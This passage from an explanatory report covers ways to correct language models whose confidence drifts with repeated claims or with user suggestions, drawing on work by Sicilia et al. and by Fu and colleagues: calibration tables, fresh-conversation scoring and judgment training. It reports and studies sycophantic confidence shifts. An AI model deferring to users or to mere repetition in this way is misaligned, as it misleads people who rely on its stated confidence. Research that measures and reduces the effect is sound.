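- Llama kept its performance on 25 other benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues measured this at a strength of 0.1, whereas the bias reduction used 3.0. Qwen lost 10.8 percentage points on average at a strength of 1.8.

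A model can usually ignore the order of two answers without losing useful information, but ignoring repetition could lose some, since several people independently reporting the same thing is good evidence for it.

### Correcting the confidence afterward

An older approach leaves the model's answer alone and adjusts the confidence attached to it. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, started from Platt scaling, which uses a model's past answers to convert a raw confidence score Z into a probability of being right:

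log-odds of being right = αZ + β

They added terms that depend on what the user did:

log-odds of being right = αZ + β + γ₁ + γ₂Z

The two γ values can vary with whether the user suggested an answer and how sure the user claimed to be. In one test on difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, the correction used only whether the user had suggested an answer. The table shows what percentage of the variation in correctness each method explained.

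| Share of suggestions that were right | Platt scaling | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 25% | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 13.1 |

The correction helped most when users were usually right and hardly at all when they were right a quarter of the time. Sicilia and colleagues refitted the scaling for each level of user accuracy, so the fit could reflect how reliable the users were. A real system would have to estimate that reliability, and the estimate would be wrong for some users.

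They tested user suggestions rather than repetition, but a developer could replace the user terms with terms for earlier exposure. If a spelling list typically raised a model's confidence from 65% to 80%, a γ₁ of about −0.77 would undo the change (with γ₂ at zero and the scaling otherwise leaving confidence unchanged). But the correction would lower confidence just as much after a reliable document as after a random list, unless the developer gave the two kinds of exposure separate terms.

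### Scoring the claim in a fresh conversation

A more direct remedy is to copy the claim into a new conversation and ask for a rating there. This removes the earlier exposure to the claim, the user's opinion and any drift caused by a long conversation. In the spelling-list example, the new rating is 65% instead of 80%.

Fresh scoring, which asks each question with no text before it, also removes any earlier information that gave the model good reason to change its answer. In the trivia experiment by Fu and colleagues, it would have avoided the extra overconfidence that false sentences caused, but it would also have lost the accuracy that correct sentences added. The model was overconfident even on the bare questions, so fresh scoring would not have made it well calibrated. The contexts in this experiment contained new information, so the results can't show how well fresh scoring works against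 repetition.

A compromise would be to carry over the evidence but not the repetition. One model could list the relevant documents and assertions, including each source only once, and another could rate the claim from that list. But the first model would still have read the original conversation and might include a weak reason because the claim seemed familiar. It may be safer to use the fresh score as a check on the original one. If the two differ by 15 points and nobody can find evidence in the conversation to explain the gap, the higher score is suspect.

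### Training the judgment itself

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in three stages, aiming to teach it new facts without spoiling its judgment of what it knows, and to improve that judgment. First, they corrected the wrong parts of the model's own answers and trained it on the corrections. Next, they trained separate parameters to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using versions of the model saved at different points in the first stage. Finally, they rewarded the model for judging whether it could answer and then either answering correctly or explaining what it didn't know.

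The table gives the results on 1,000 new questions. The ranking score is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher judgment score than one it gets wrong, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Stage | Accuracy | Ranking score | Said it could answer, but was wrong | Said it couldn't, but was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
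| New facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| Judgment training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| Rewards | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The second-to-last column is a share of the questions the model got wrong, and the last column is a share of those it got right. By the signal detection formulas, the model became better at recognizing what it could answer (d′ rose from 0.69 in the original model to 1.07 after the final stage) and less ready to say yes (c rose from −0.82 to −0.36). Another training method, EliCal, achieved a ranking score of 0.810 on the original model, but accuracy fell to 62.2%.

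The researchers did not test this training against repeated claims. The model in their trivia experiment had already received the training, so it did not make the model immune to false sentences. A model trained mostly on bare questions may also discount any unfamiliar text, including a useful document.

The judgment also needs retraining when the model's knowledge changes. When it was trained only in the first round, the share of questions the model got wrong that it was judged able to answer rose from 45.5% to 75.2% after two further rounds of new facts. Retraining in each round brought the share down to 19.5%.

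### Keeping useful repetition

A remedy for spillover should make a model ignore repetition that adds no evidence, but not independent reports. To check this, the crossed experiment should also compare copies of one witness's statement with statements from independent witnesses. Suppose that a witness is 1.5 times as likely to support a true claim as a false one, and that a model starts out 50% confident in a claim. Nine copies of one witness's supporting statement should raise its confidence to 60%. Support from nine independent witnesses multiplies the odds by 1.5⁹, or about 38, and should raise it to 97%. If a remedy brings the model down to 60% in both cases, it has removed the spillover by making the model worse at weighing evidence.
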